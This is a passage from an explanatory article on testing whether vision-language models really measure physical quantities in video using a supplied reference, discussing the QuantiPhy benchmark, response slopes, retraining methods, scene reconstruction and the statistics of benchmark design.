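Photographs contain other clues to distance, so the researchers also rendered a tunnel in which objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. Moving an object around the tunnel changes its height in the picture but not its distance. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored 67.3% when height agreed with distance and 55.2% when it didn't. With reasoning, it scored 98.0% and 92.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better when the two conflicted, so not all vision-language models depend on height as a cue to distance.

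A second version of the tunnel tests size, since a closer object usually looks larger. The researchers kept both distances fixed and changed the sizes in steps, so that the farther object ranged from a third to three times the size of the nearer one. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that each model gave to the correct answer at the two extremes.

| Model | Farther object smaller | Farther object larger |
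|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Molmo-7B after training on 2 million spatial examples | 88.8 | 64.3 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 53.0 | 48.7 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B after the same training | 89.5 | 68.9 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 80.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.7 | 51.5 |

After training, the gap grew from 6 to 25 points for Molmo and from 4 to 21 for NVILA. Min and colleagues conclude that such training often makes models rely more on the size cue. But both models also improved on conflicting items, where size is misleading, by 9 and 20 points. A model that scores close to 50% can hardly have a gap, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B shows, so the gap widens partly because the model has begun to judge distance at all. Accuracy on conflicting items is therefore the better measure of progress. All the models in this size test are small, and the results for height suggest that stronger models may do better.

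### Equal scores with different errors

ChatGPT-5.1 scored nearly as well as people on QuantiPhy, but it may not have missed the same questions. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, compared answers item by item on Physion, a set of 1,200 simulated clips. Each clip stops early, and the task is to predict whether two objects will touch. Classifiers trained on features from the encoder V-JEPA 2 were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people.

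The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The majority vote of eight classifiers matched that of about 100 people on 73.6% of clips. Chance agreement is about 49%, so κ is 0.48. The majority votes of two halves of the human group matched on 95.2% of clips, which gives a κ of 0.91.

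The comparison with 0.91 exaggerates the difference. Individual mistakes largely cancel out in the vote of about 50 people, so two single people would agree less often than two halves of the panel. The classifiers and people also made some of the same errors. If their errors had been unrelated, their accuracies imply that they would have disagreed on about 39% of the clips, rather than the observed 26.4%.

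Still, the classifiers' errors differ systematically from people's. The classifiers scored 11.8 points higher than people on scenes with linked objects and 10.5 points lower on rows of dominoes. Li, Zheng and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on the visible layout, whereas people imagine what will happen next. Their evidence is correlational, and they acknowledge that it doesn't reveal the mechanism. The classifiers learned from about 8,000 labelled clips, so a vision-language model answering without such training might make different mistakes.

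Another check is to ask a model to locate an event in time and space as well as answer the question. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (Osmanli, Cheng and Gong, 2026) does this with a benchmark built from 1,560 clips. A model that guessed the answer correctly from the wording of the question would have no basis for locating the event.

### New numbers from a template

For problems in text, a program can create the near-identical partner by changing the numbers. If the question asks for the sliding block's stopping distance, v²/(2μg), the program draws new values for the speed v and the friction coefficient μ and calculates the new answer. With v = 3 m/s and μ = 0.25, the block stops after 1.84 m, and with v = 6 m/s and the same μ, it stops after 7.35 m. A model that repeats 1.84 m from a published version will get the second question wrong. DECOY also creates several versions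 of each physics problem, but changes only details that don't affect the answer.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned 100 problems from the widely used school maths test GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the models tested did worse on the new versions than on the published problems, though the drop was small for the strongest. *ABench-Physics* (2025) extended the idea to difficult physics. It combines 400 fixed problems at graduate or olympiad level with 100 whose conditions a program varies, and the models it tested had trouble with the variations.

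A lower score on new numbers doesn't prove that a model memorized the old ones. The new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, which designers can check by comparing the published problem with many generated versions. The scoring rule can also lower the score. A model that has memorized nothing and solves each version with a probability of 90% will score only 73% if it must solve three versions to get credit.

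### Familiar ranges and small responses

Templates usually produce realistic numbers, which helps a model that guesses if the scoring is tolerant. Suppose someone regenerated the question about the yellow car with lengths drawn evenly between 4 and 5.5 m. The correct width is always 0.43 times the length, so a model that ignored the length and always answered 2.04 m would always be within 20%, and would get an MRA of about 90 under QuantiPhy's looser tolerances. If the lengths were instead drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.5 to 50 m, the same answer would score about 25. Regeneration therefore tests whether a model uses scale only if the range is wide compared with the tolerance.

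Pairs with a choice of answers have a different weakness, because the model's answer only has to change in the right direction. Suppose a pair gives the car's length as 5.67 m and then 56.7 m, and asks each time whether the car is wider than 2.5 m. The correct widths are 2.44 m and 24.4 m, so the answers are "no" and "yes". A model with a response slope of 0.1 would estimate 2.44 m and 3.07 m and get both right, although its second estimate is an eighth of the true width.

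Asking for both widths as numbers would expose this model. If the correct answers are y and αy and each estimate must be within a relative error t, a fixed answer has to be below (1 + t)y and above (1 − t)αy. That is impossible once

α ≥ (1 + t) ÷ (1 − t)

The two lengths must therefore differ by a factor of about 1.2 for a tolerance of 10%, 3 for 50% and 19 for 90%. With a factor of 10 and a tolerance of 50%, the second estimate would have to exceed 12.2 m, so both the fixed answer and the model with a slope of 0.1 would fail. As in the rescaling tests, a model that multiplied each length by a remembered ratio would still pass.

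## What prompting, training and scene reconstruction change

Better prompts, further training and added measuring software can each raise a model's QuantiPhy score. The gain may come from following the supplied reference more closely or from guessing better. To tell which, researchers have to measure the response slope as well as the score. Tan and colleagues measured both when they retrained a small model. Only scores are available for the other interventions below.

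### Asking for the measurements one at a time

A model that can measure but doesn't bother to might do better if the prompt spells out the calculation. Li and colleagues split each question into four and asked them in order:

1. What is the reference object's size, speed or acceleration in pixels?
2. How do pixels convert to real-world units?
3. What is the requested quantity in pixels?
4. What is the requested quantity in real-world units?

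For the width of the yellow car, the correct answers to the successive steps are 135 pixels, 0.042 m per pixel, 58 pixels and 2.44 m. The researchers passed each numerical answer to the next step and left out any step that produced no number. They used the same 161 questions as in their tests without video and with altered references.

| Model | Asked directly | Four steps | Asked directly, no video |
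|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 27.7 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 23.1 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 22.4 | 36.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5 | 21.0 | 24.9 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 25.9 | 16.6 |

Of the 21 models in the full results, 18 scored lower with the four steps, and the median change was a loss of 11 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the models can't reliably answer the intermediate questions, so early errors carry through to the final answer. Suppose a model puts the car's length at 90 pixels instead of 135 and its width at 87 instead of 58. Each measurement is off by a factor of 1.5. The calculated width is then 87/90 × 5.67 = 5.48 m, which scores zero, while the remembered width of 1.8 m would have scored 0.7.

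A model can therefore score lower while making more use of the video and the reference. If each pixel measurement typically scatters by a factor of 1.5, the calculated answers scatter by a factor of about 1.8. By the earlier log-normal calculation, such answers score a little over 50, while a constant guess scores 72 if the objects vary by a factor of 1.35. This may be why nine of the thirteen models also tested without video scored lower with the video and four steps than with no video.

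ChatGPT-5 improved the most, from 34.2 to 53.7. But it had scored 50.8 without the video, and its 34.2 probably reflects faulty runs, so most of the gain may be recovery from those runs. The small model Fuyu-8B gained 7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained half a point.

Li and colleagues did not test the four steps with altered references, so their effect on the slope is unknown. A model that actually carried out the steps would have a slope of 1 however inaccurate its measurements were, because the calculation uses the reference only as a multiplier.

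Score differences between studies can be as large as any of these effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.8 in Li and colleagues' main evaluation and 50.2 on a different set of questions from Tan and colleagues. Crediting a gain to an intervention requires comparing scores from the same questions and procedure.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Tan and colleagues tried to correct a model's answers without retraining it. They first asked the model for its best estimate with no reference in the prompt, then looked for the supplied scale at which its normal answer matched that estimate.

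Suppose a model estimates the yellow car's width by combining its measurement, given a weight of 0.7, with an expected car width of 1.8 m. With the true length of 5.67 m, its estimate is 2.23 m, which lies between 1.8 m and the correct 2.44 m. Shortening the stated length lowers the estimate, which reaches 1.8 m when the length is 4.18 m. At that length the measured and expected widths are equal, so combining them doesn't distort the estimate. The ratio of width to length is then 1.8/4.18, or 0.43, the same as on the screen, and multiplying it by 5.67 m gives the correct width.

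The correction needs consistent answers, because it magnifies errors in them more as the slope s shrinks. A 10% error in the model's answers changes the ratio by a factor of 1.1^(1/s), which is 1.15 at a slope of 0.7 and 2.6 at a slope of 0.1. The correction is therefore least reliable on questions with a low slope, which need it most. On simulated videos, it lowered the average score by 4.7 points compared with asking once. Applying it only to questions with a high enough slope reduced the loss to 0.2 points.

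### Training a model on its own rescaled answers

Tan and colleagues had more success with training. Their method, Equivariance Self-Distillation (EquiSD), trains a model on its own answers and needs no answer key. It relies on the rule that multiplying every supplied quantity by α multiplies the correct answer by α. The steps are:

1. Ask the untrained model the original question and record its answer, ŷ(1).
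2. Divide that answer by the reference ρ to get the model's own estimate of the ratio, R̂ = ŷ(1)/ρ.
3. Multiply the reference and any camera distances in the question by a factor α.
4. Train the model to answer the altered question with αρR̂.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other values of α.

If the untrained model estimates the yellow car's width as 1.8 m, R̂ is 1.8/5.67 = 0.32. At α = 20, the question gives the car's length as 113.4 m, and the training target is 20 × 5.67 × 0.32 = 36 m, while the correct answer is about 49 m. Training on this target preserves the model's original error but teaches it to scale its answer by the same factor as the reference length.

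A variant queries the model at five scales and takes the median of the five ratios. It raised the slope slightly further, but the average score was 2 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Tan and colleagues therefore kept the version that needs only one query per question.

The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on simulated videos of projectiles, collisions, pendulums and blocks on ramps. The untrained model gave a valid answer to 338 of the 400 training questions, and they used each of those 338 at three values of α between 0.05 and 20. Training took 32 minutes on a laptop. They then tested the model on 120 questions about sliding blocks, which it had not seen in training, and on 159 QuantiPhy questions.

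For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on the simulator's exact answers or rescaled the references and targets differently. Each average in the table covers five scales from α = 0.05 to 20.

| Training targets | Sliding blocks: MRA at α = 1 | Average MRA | Slope | QuantiPhy: MRA at α = 1 | Average MRA | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 27.7 | 20.8 | 0.66 | 29.8 | 17.1 | 0.33 |
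| Own answers, α = 1 only | 29.3 | 25.9 | 0.71 | 28.6 | 18.5 | 0.29 |
| Own answers, only the reference rescaled | 30.8 | 17.0 | 0.06 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 0.01 |
| Own answers, both rescaled (EquiSD) | 36.0 | 30.0 | 0.94 | 31.1 | 23.4 | 0.57 |
| Exact answers, α = 1 only | 37.1 | 18.8 | 0.18 | 32.6 | 16.0 | 0.06 |
| Exact answers, both rescaled | 35.2 | 34.8 | 0.92 | 29.1 | 23.9 | 0.69 |

EquiSD raised the slope from 0.66 to 0.94 on the sliding blocks and from 0.33 to 0.57 on QuantiPhy. The average score rose by 9.2 points on the blocks (95% interval 6.6 to 11.8) and by 6.4 points on QuantiPhy (4.6 to 8.2). The model also improved at α = 0.02 and α = 50, which are outside the training range, so it had learned more than the five factors used in training.

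Better use of scale explains only part of the gain on the sliding blocks. Training on the model's own answers at only the true scale raised the average by 5.0 points but hardly changed the slope. The untrained model had given no valid answer to 62 of the 400 training questions, so it may just have learned to reply in the right format. On QuantiPhy, that kind of training gained only 1.4 points, so most of the 6.4-point gain there must come from rescaling.

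The improvement would barely show on an ordinary leaderboard. With true references, EquiSD raised the QuantiPhy score by only 1.3 points, and at α = 0.5 the trained model scored 5.3 points lower than the untrained one. Close to the true scale, a model that assumes typical sizes is often nearly right, and training with EquiSD removes some of that advantage.

#### Exact answers can teach a model to ignore the reference

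Training on the simulator's exact answers at the true scale raised the score at that scale from 27.7 to 37.1, but the slope fell from 0.66 to 0.18, so a tenfold change in the reference changed the answer by a factor of 1.5, down from 4.6 before training. This is the most direct evidence that optimizing a model for the benchmark score can reduce its use of the supplied scale.

The likely reason is that exact answers also reveal which magnitudes are common in the simulator. For instance, stopping distances there are often about half a metre, so a model can reduce its training error by learning to answer with values near that. The test videos had the same mix of scales as the training videos, so this also helped at α = 1.

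Training only at the true scale doesn't explain the loss by itself. The model trained on its own answers saw nearly the same questions, also at the true scale, and its slope rose slightly to 0.71. The two versions differed mainly in the answers they learned from. Rescaling the exact answers along with the references raised the slope to 0.92 and lowered the score at α = 1 by only 2 points. Exact answers are therefore useful for training if the model has to give them at many scales.

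On QuantiPhy, one version had learned to keep its answer fixed while the reference changed. Its slope fell from 0.33 to 0.01, so it practically ignored the reference, yet its score with true references stayed at 29.8. The version trained on exact answers at the true scale scored 32.6 with a slope of 0.06, and the version trained on rescaled exact answers scored 29.1 with a slope of 0.69. Ranking by the ordinary score would put the version trained at the true scale first, even though it nearly ignores the reference. Its 3.5-point lead over the version trained on rescaled answers could be due to chance, but the difference in slope is far larger.

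Here a model gained points while making less use of an input, which fits the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which pursuing the measure harms the goal. This goes further than the result of Brown and colleagues' experiment with VSI-Bench's templates, where a model gained points without coming to depend much more on the video.

#### How far the training results extend

These results come from one small model trained on one collection of simulated videos. The model saw only six small frames per video. A stronger model that measures well would have less to gain from learning typical magnitudes. Tan and colleagues also used only one kind of scene, the sliding block, for the simulated test.

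EquiSD reportedly achieved 93% of the QuantiPhy gain from rescaled exact answers. Exact answers led by an estimated half a point, but the interval runs from 2.6 points in their favour to 1.7 in EquiSD's, so the 93% figure is less precise than it looks. EquiSD did better on internet footage, while exact answers did better on laboratory recordings. This is consistent with the exact answers carrying information about the simulator's typical magnitudes, which helps only when the test videos have similar magnitudes.

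### Fitting a measurable scene to the video

Instead of changing the model, one can take the measurement out of its hands. *SceneRuler*, from November 2026, does this with a scene made of simple shapes. It works in five steps:

1. Software outlines each relevant object in the video frames.
2. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 describes the structure of the scene: which objects it contains, what they rest on, and whether each one is rolling, falling or standing still. It also says which object each supplied quantity belongs to.
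3. A fitting program adjusts the sizes, positions, speeds and camera until the shapes match the outlines.
4. The program checks whether the video and the supplied quantities determine the answer.
5. GPT-6.1 looks at the video and the fitted scene and gives the final answer.

The fit in step 3 looks for the scene with the smallest total of

(mismatch between shapes and outlines) ÷ (noise in the outlines)² + ((size − usual size) ÷ spread of usual sizes)²

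and it has to reproduce the supplied reference exactly. The first term covers every object and frame. The second applies only where GPT-6.1 has suggested a usual size, and the program rejects any such suggestion for the quantity in the question. The remembered 1.8 m could not enter the fit for the width of the yellow car. A small extra term keeps quantities that the video doesn't constrain close to their starting values.

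Physical laws reduce the number of unknowns. A ball in free flight follows

position = p₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

with gravity acting downwards. However many frames the flight lasts, the program only has to find the starting position p₀ and the starting velocity v₀, each with three components. A noisy outline in one frame therefore affects the speed much less than it would if the program compared two neighbouring frames.

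#### When the scene determines the answer

The fitting program always produces numbers, even for things the video doesn't show, so step 4 checks whether they are meaningful. The program withholds a measurement if equally good fits disagree about the answer or if the uncertainty exceeds a quarter of the quantity's natural scale. In one case it withheld a speed of 4.0 m/s because the uncertainty, 1.02 m/s, was just over the limit.

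The program also tests separately whether the scale is fixed. It enlarges every length, speed and acceleration by 1%, except those fixed by the reference, gravity or a usual size. If the enlarged scene fits just as well, nothing fixes the scale. All 158 QuantiPhy questions passed, 127 on the supplied facts alone and 31 with the help of gravity.

The scene determined the answer to 47 of the 158 questions (30%). Final answers scored 78.1 on those and 67.9 on the other 111. This 10.2-point difference is only moderate evidence that the check identifies good measurements, because its standard error is about 6 points if scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 35 points. The 47 questions may also have been easier.

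#### Comparison with other systems

*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs each object in a video as a 3D mesh, tracks its position and orientation, and fits equations of motion. The system builds this model once per video, before it receives any questions, and can then change it, for example by removing a ball to check which collisions still happen.

On CLEVRER, a set of questions about simulated collisions, PhysMind raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 34.3% to 72.6%. It scored 70.6% on questions about what would have happened under different conditions, compared with 51.3% for GPT-5.5, but only 67.0% on predicting what happens next, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5.5. The answers are not physical measurements, so a model can get them right without getting the scale right.

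Code as Worlds, another system from 2026, uses an agent to write a scene as a program, run it and check it against the video. Thinking with Spatial Code describes each object as a box with a position in every frame and passes the description to a language model. The SceneRuler paper compares all of these on the same 158 questions, along with two models that answered directly.

| System | 2D, size given | 2D, motion given | 3D, size given | 3D, motion given | Overall MRA |
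|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneRuler | 64.4 | 80.3 | 71.2 | 67.9 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, asked directly | 59.7 | 65.9 | 67.4 | 56.6 | 62.4 |
| Code as Worlds, 9 billion parameters | 55.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, asked directly | 51.2 | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.5 | 52.1 |
| PhysMind | 30.0 | 50.8 | 41.2 | 47.0 | 42.3 |
| Thinking with Spatial Code | 22.2 | 25.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 | 29.6 |

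SceneRuler's lead of 8.5 points over Gemini 4 Carbon overstates what reconstruction contributes. Gemini gave no answer to 11 questions, which counted as zero. If it had done as well on those as on the rest, it would have scored about 67. SceneRuler also uses a different model, GPT-6.1, and none of the baselines is GPT-6.1 answering directly, so part of the lead could come from the choice of model.

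SceneRuler leads Gemini by 14 and 11 points when the reference is a speed or an acceleration, but by only 5 and 4 points when it is a size. Models had their lowest slopes on questions that give a speed or an acceleration and ask for a size, so reconstruction may help most where models otherwise neglect the reference. Gemini's missing answers could also explain the larger leads if most of them were in those categories.

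PhysMind shows that a detailed reconstruction doesn't guarantee use of the supplied scale. In this comparison, it answered 90 questions by measuring the reconstructed meshes, using a scale from software that estimates depth from the picture and ignoring the reference. For the other 68, it fell back on a direct answer from Gemini 3 Flash. Multiplying the reference would not change any of the 90 measured answers, so their slope is 0 by design. Resizing the whole reconstruction so that the reference object had its stated size would fix this fault.

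#### Does SceneRuler follow the reference?

When the supplied facts alone fix the scale, the fitted scene should grow in proportion to them, but the final answer might not. GPT-6.1 receives the fitted scene without the result of the check in step 4, and its prompt includes a warning that the scene may be wrong. If the scene contains a car 5,670 m long, the model could disregard the scene and answer with an ordinary width.

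On the 47 questions where the fitted scene determined the answer, GPT-6.1 kept the measured value to within 1% on 36 and replaced it with its own number on 11. These changes raised the score from 74.5 to 78.1, so they helped on balance when the references were true. They could lower the score when the references are altered, if GPT-6.1 corrects towards usual sizes. The published results include tests of what sets the scale of the fitted scene, but no test of the final answers with rescaled references.

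In 31 questions, gravity also fixes the scale. The program uses 9.81 m/s² for gravity on Earth unless the question gives another value, so multiplying the reference alone would create a contradiction. A fair test would have to rescale gravity too or leave those questions out.

The system's main advantage is that people can trace its mistakes. Its developers examined the 24 answers that scored below 50. In eight cases the description of the scene was wrong, for example because it used a single law for a motion that changed partway. In two others the system misread the scale, for instance by mistaking half-centimetre marks on a ruler for centimetre marks, which made every length wrong by the same factor.

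Four of the 24 cases appear to be errors in QuantiPhy's answer key. One video shows an opening about as tall as the 0.21 m ball beside it, but the listed height is 10 m. A system that measured the opening correctly would score zero on that question.

The method is transparent but slow. The fit takes a median of 21 minutes per question and took more than five hours on the slowest one, so the method suits offline measurement rather than use in a robot or car that has to react quickly.

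### QuantiPhy scores since December 2025

| Date | Who or what answered | Questions | MRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | People | On 18 videos | 55.6 |
| December 2025 | ChatGPT-5.1 | Full benchmark | 53.1 |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 159 validation questions | 52.6 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 158 validation questions | 62.4 |
| November 2026 | SceneRuler with GPT-6.1 | 158 validation questions | 70.9 |

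The best scores have risen by 9 points for a model that answers directly and by 18 points with reconstruction. The validation questions don't seem to be much easier than the full benchmark, since GPT-5.1 scored only 42.0 on them in Tan and colleagues' test. But that test used 16 frames per video, while Gemini 4 Carbon received the whole video, so the 20-point gap between the two models is not all due to Gemini being better. In June 2026, the leaderboard on Li and colleagues' project website listed only the original 21 models.

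Gemini 4 Carbon now scores higher than people did, but the human average of 55.6 is a rough estimate. Participants answered one to three questions on each of 18 videos, or at most 54 questions. With a standard deviation of 35 points per question, the choice of questions alone gives the average a standard error of 5 to 8 points. People also estimated by eye, whereas software can locate an object to the nearest pixel. Li and colleagues point out that a system that measured properly should score far above 55.6.

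Nobody has published a response slope for Gemini 4 Carbon or GPT-6.1, the highest-scoring models, so the rise in scores could reflect better measurement, better guesses or both.

### The NeurIPS competition

The QuantiPhy Challenge was a NeurIPS 2026 competition. Teams of up to five could enter a main track open to any model, an open-weight track restricted to publicly available models and tools, or both. Each track ranked entries only by MRA.

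According to the QuantiPhy competition website, teams uploaded a file with one number per question and saw their scores on a live leaderboard during the development phase. A team that fine-tuned an open model on simulated videos with true references would be using the method that lowered the slope in Tan and colleagues' experiment, and a ranking by MRA alone would not reveal any drop in the slope.

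The organizers have checked and announced the top three teams in each track, who are due to present their methods at a workshop in Sydney on 11 and 12 December 2026. The rules also give these teams 14 days from notification to publish a package for reproducing their results, which would let other researchers run the winning systems with altered references.

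## Combining the checks in one evaluation

Each of the checks described so far misses some kind of fault. To see which, imagine six solvers taking a test like QuantiPhy, where every question supplies a reference length and asks for the size of an object in a video:

- The measurer compares pixel lengths, converts them with the reference, and is typically off by 7%.
- The size guesser gives the object's usual size.
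- The ratio multiplier multiplies the reference by the usual ratio of the two lengths.
- The partial follower measures equally well, but gives its measurement a weight of 0.7 and the usual size a weight of 0.3.
- The pattern learner has trained on similar questions and knows which answers are common in this test.
- The halver measures well but always gives half the correct size, perhaps because it reports radii instead of diameters.

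The scores below come from the log-normal formula for constant guesses, with QuantiPhy's looser tolerances. They assume that about two thirds of sizes and ratios lie within a factor of 1.35 of the usual ones, and that the pattern learner reduces that factor to 1.22. Without the video, the solvers that measure fall back on the usual size, and the halver halves that size too. Each pair has two videos with the same text, but the object's true size differs between them by a factor of two. A solver passes a pair if both its answers are within 25% of the correct ones.

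| Solver | Nominal accuracy | Blind score | Response slope | Same answer in another unit | Passes paired videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurer | 94 | 72 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Size guesser | 72 | 72 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Ratio multiplier | 72 | 72 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Partial follower | 90 | 72 | 0.7 | Yes | Mostly |
| Pattern learner | 80 | 80 | 0 or 1 | Yes | No |
| Halver | 45 | 47 | 1 | Yes | No |

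The ratio multiplier has a slope of 1, and ChatGPT-5.1 had nearly the same slope for the width of the 5,670 m car. Only the checks that remove or change the video show that the ratio multiplier doesn't use it. Its score stays at 72 without the video, and it gives the same answer to both videos in a pair.

The partial follower scores only four points lower than the measurer and passes most pairs, so the slope is the only clear sign of its fault. The pattern learner's slope is 0 if it has learned common answers and 1 if it has learned common ratios.

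The halver is the kind of model Tan and colleagues warn about, one that is "wrong by the same factor at every scale", so its two answers to a pair differ by the correct factor. It measures every object, but its blind score is slightly higher than its score with the video, which would normally suggest that it ignores the video. It is the easiest faulty solver to repair, since doubling its answers would make it as good as the measurer.

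The measurer and the size guesser have the same blind score, so the useful figure is how much each score rises when the video is added. The unit test doesn't separate these six solvers, since they all convert units correctly and answer consistently. It is still worth including because real models often fail it.

### Construct validity

The question behind this table is whether a test measures what it claims to, which psychologists call construct validity. They developed the idea for attributes that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These shares are approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer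 and reviewers agreed only moderately on a double-checked sample. The review excluded benchmarks that require video.

Two recommendations from Bean and colleagues apply directly to physical measurement. The first is that if a benchmark requires world knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, that knowledge should be tested separately and the score adjusted for it. A blind test can separately measure a model's knowledge of typical sizes. The second is that questions should represent the whole range of the task. Their example is a mathematics exam taken without calculators, which uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Ordinary-sized objects make a physics benchmark easier in much the same way.

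Philosophers disagree about what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts:

- On the causal account, the ability must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.
- On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the score.
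- On the nomological account, a theory states how the ability relates to other abilities and to observable results, and researchers check whether scores follow that pattern.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for broad abilities such as reasoning, whose meaning is disputed. Measuring with a supplied reference is a much narrower ability. The formula y = ρR specifies exactly how the answer should change with the text and the video, so evaluators can test most of the expected pattern by changing one or the other. On the inferential account, a score that comes partly from typical sizes may justify using a model to estimate the widths of ordinary cars, but not to measure an unfamiliar machine part.

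Researchers often support a test's validity by showing that it correlates more with tests of the same ability than with tests of different ones. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows why correlations between models can mislead. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so the "abilities" that standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores often reflect model size. Two video benchmarks could therefore rank models similarly even if one rewarded measurement and the other knowledge of typical sizes. Changing the inputs to a single model avoids this problem because the model's size stays the same.

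### A benchmark with 200 questions

The following design combines the checks. The numbers are a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

The combined evaluation has 20 categories of object with ten questions each. Within a category, the true values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the largest is ten times the smallest. Designers can simulate objects with unusual values or choose categories that vary a lot anyway, such as boxes and boats. They then pair the smallest value with the sixth smallest, the second with the seventh, and so on. This gives 100 pairs of videos whose true values differ by a factor of 3.6. Both videos in a pair come with the same question and the same reference.

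Under the stricter MRA tolerances, which stop at 50%, no single number can earn points on both videos in such a pair, so even a program that had memorized the answer key could score at most 50 without seeing the video. The same limit applies to the ratio multiplier, because the reference is the same both times. A constant guess in the middle of each category's range would score about 22.

Spreading the values also identifies the partial follower without any rescaling. If the usual size is in the middle of the range, the partial follower's accuracy with true references drops to about 65, while the measurer scores 93. However, the set no longer resembles everyday scenes, so its scores would underestimate how well a model does on ordinary objects.

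The questions should use sizes and motion equally often as references and as targets, with 25 pairs for each combination of reference and target. A benchmark that asked models only to infer sizes from other sizes would have weaker construct validity. It would underrepresent the ability because it would leave out the questions on which models neglect the reference most.

The designers should publish three baselines with the questions: a constant answer for each category, a constant ratio for each category, and a text-only model trained on other questions from the same templates. The text-only model takes little compute. Brown and colleagues ran their stress test on the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench in about 36 minutes on one graphics processor. But 100 different texts might be too few for a model to learn from, so the designers should generate extra questions for training.

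The rescaling test multiplies all supplied quantities, including camera distances and any stated gravity, by 1/40, 1/12, 1/3, 3, 12 and 40. Each factor's reciprocal is also in the set, so neither scaling up nor scaling down dominates the average. None of the factors is a power of ten, so the rescaled values don't look like unit errors. The prompt tells the model to accept the supplied values.

| Run | Queries per model |
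|---|---|
| Original questions | 200 |
| Identical prompts, repeated | 200 |
| Reference in another unit | 200 |
| Six altered scales | 1,200 |
| No video, one query per pair | 100 |
| Total | 1,900 |

The paired videos cost nothing extra because they are the original questions. The repeated prompts provide the baseline for the unit test.

The total is close to the 1,932 queries that Li and colleagues ran on each model that took all three of their tests, with true references, altered references and no video. If a model often fails to give a number and the evaluators allow five attempts, as Li and colleagues did, the total could reach 9,500. Rescaling only one video from each pair would save 600 queries. The number of queries matters more for slow systems. At *SceneRuler*'s median of 21 minutes per question, running the 1,800 queries with video one after another would take about 26 days, unless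 the system reused its work on each video.

### Intervals for accuracy and slope

A benchmark of 200 questions can't separate models that are close together. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 35 points, the average has a standard error of 35/√200, or 2.5 points. That assumes independent questions, but a model that misjudges one video in a pair may also misjudge the other. With n questions in each related group and a correlation of r between them, the standard error grows by a factor of about

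√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

For pairs with r = 0.3, this is 1.14, which gives a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way.

Allowing for related questions increases the estimated uncertainty more when the groups are larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that this adjustment tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The effect was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark on research ideas with 200 groups of six comparisons. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11 to 27% and left the ranking unchanged.

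Tan and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling questions, but their 159 questions cover only 24 videos. If scores within a video have a correlation of r = 0.3, the intervals should be about 1.6 times as wide. This is a rough guide, because the differences they report between training methods may be less correlated within a video than raw scores are. The interval for EquiSD's 6.4-point gain on QuantiPhy would still exclude zero after this correction.

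To compare two models, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the confidence interval for the difference shrinks from ±7.8 points to ±5.5. Averaging the scores for the original and repeated answers would narrow it further. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to narrow the interval, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions.

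Results for single categories need other methods. If a model gets all five pairs in a category right, the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though five pairs leave much uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian interval for small samples. If every success rate is assumed to be equally likely at the start, the Bayesian interval for this category runs from 54% to nearly 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 right-or-wrong questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, so the score over all 100 pairs should also get a Bayesian interval.

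The slope also needs an interval, calculated by resampling pairs. A median can hide questions on which the model ignores the reference, so the report should also give the share of slopes below 0.5 and a separate median for each combination of reference and target. If the share is 35%, its interval is about seven percentage points either way.

### When the checks become targets

If a leaderboard rewarded a high slope, developers could produce one without improving measurement. Tan and colleagues' training variant that queried the model at five scales raised the slope on sliding blocks from 0.66 to 1.00, but raised accuracy at the true scale only from 27.7 to 28.6. The model had learned to follow the reference, which is useful, but it was hardly better at measuring. A developer could even build the ratio multiplier, which needs only a list of typical ratios.

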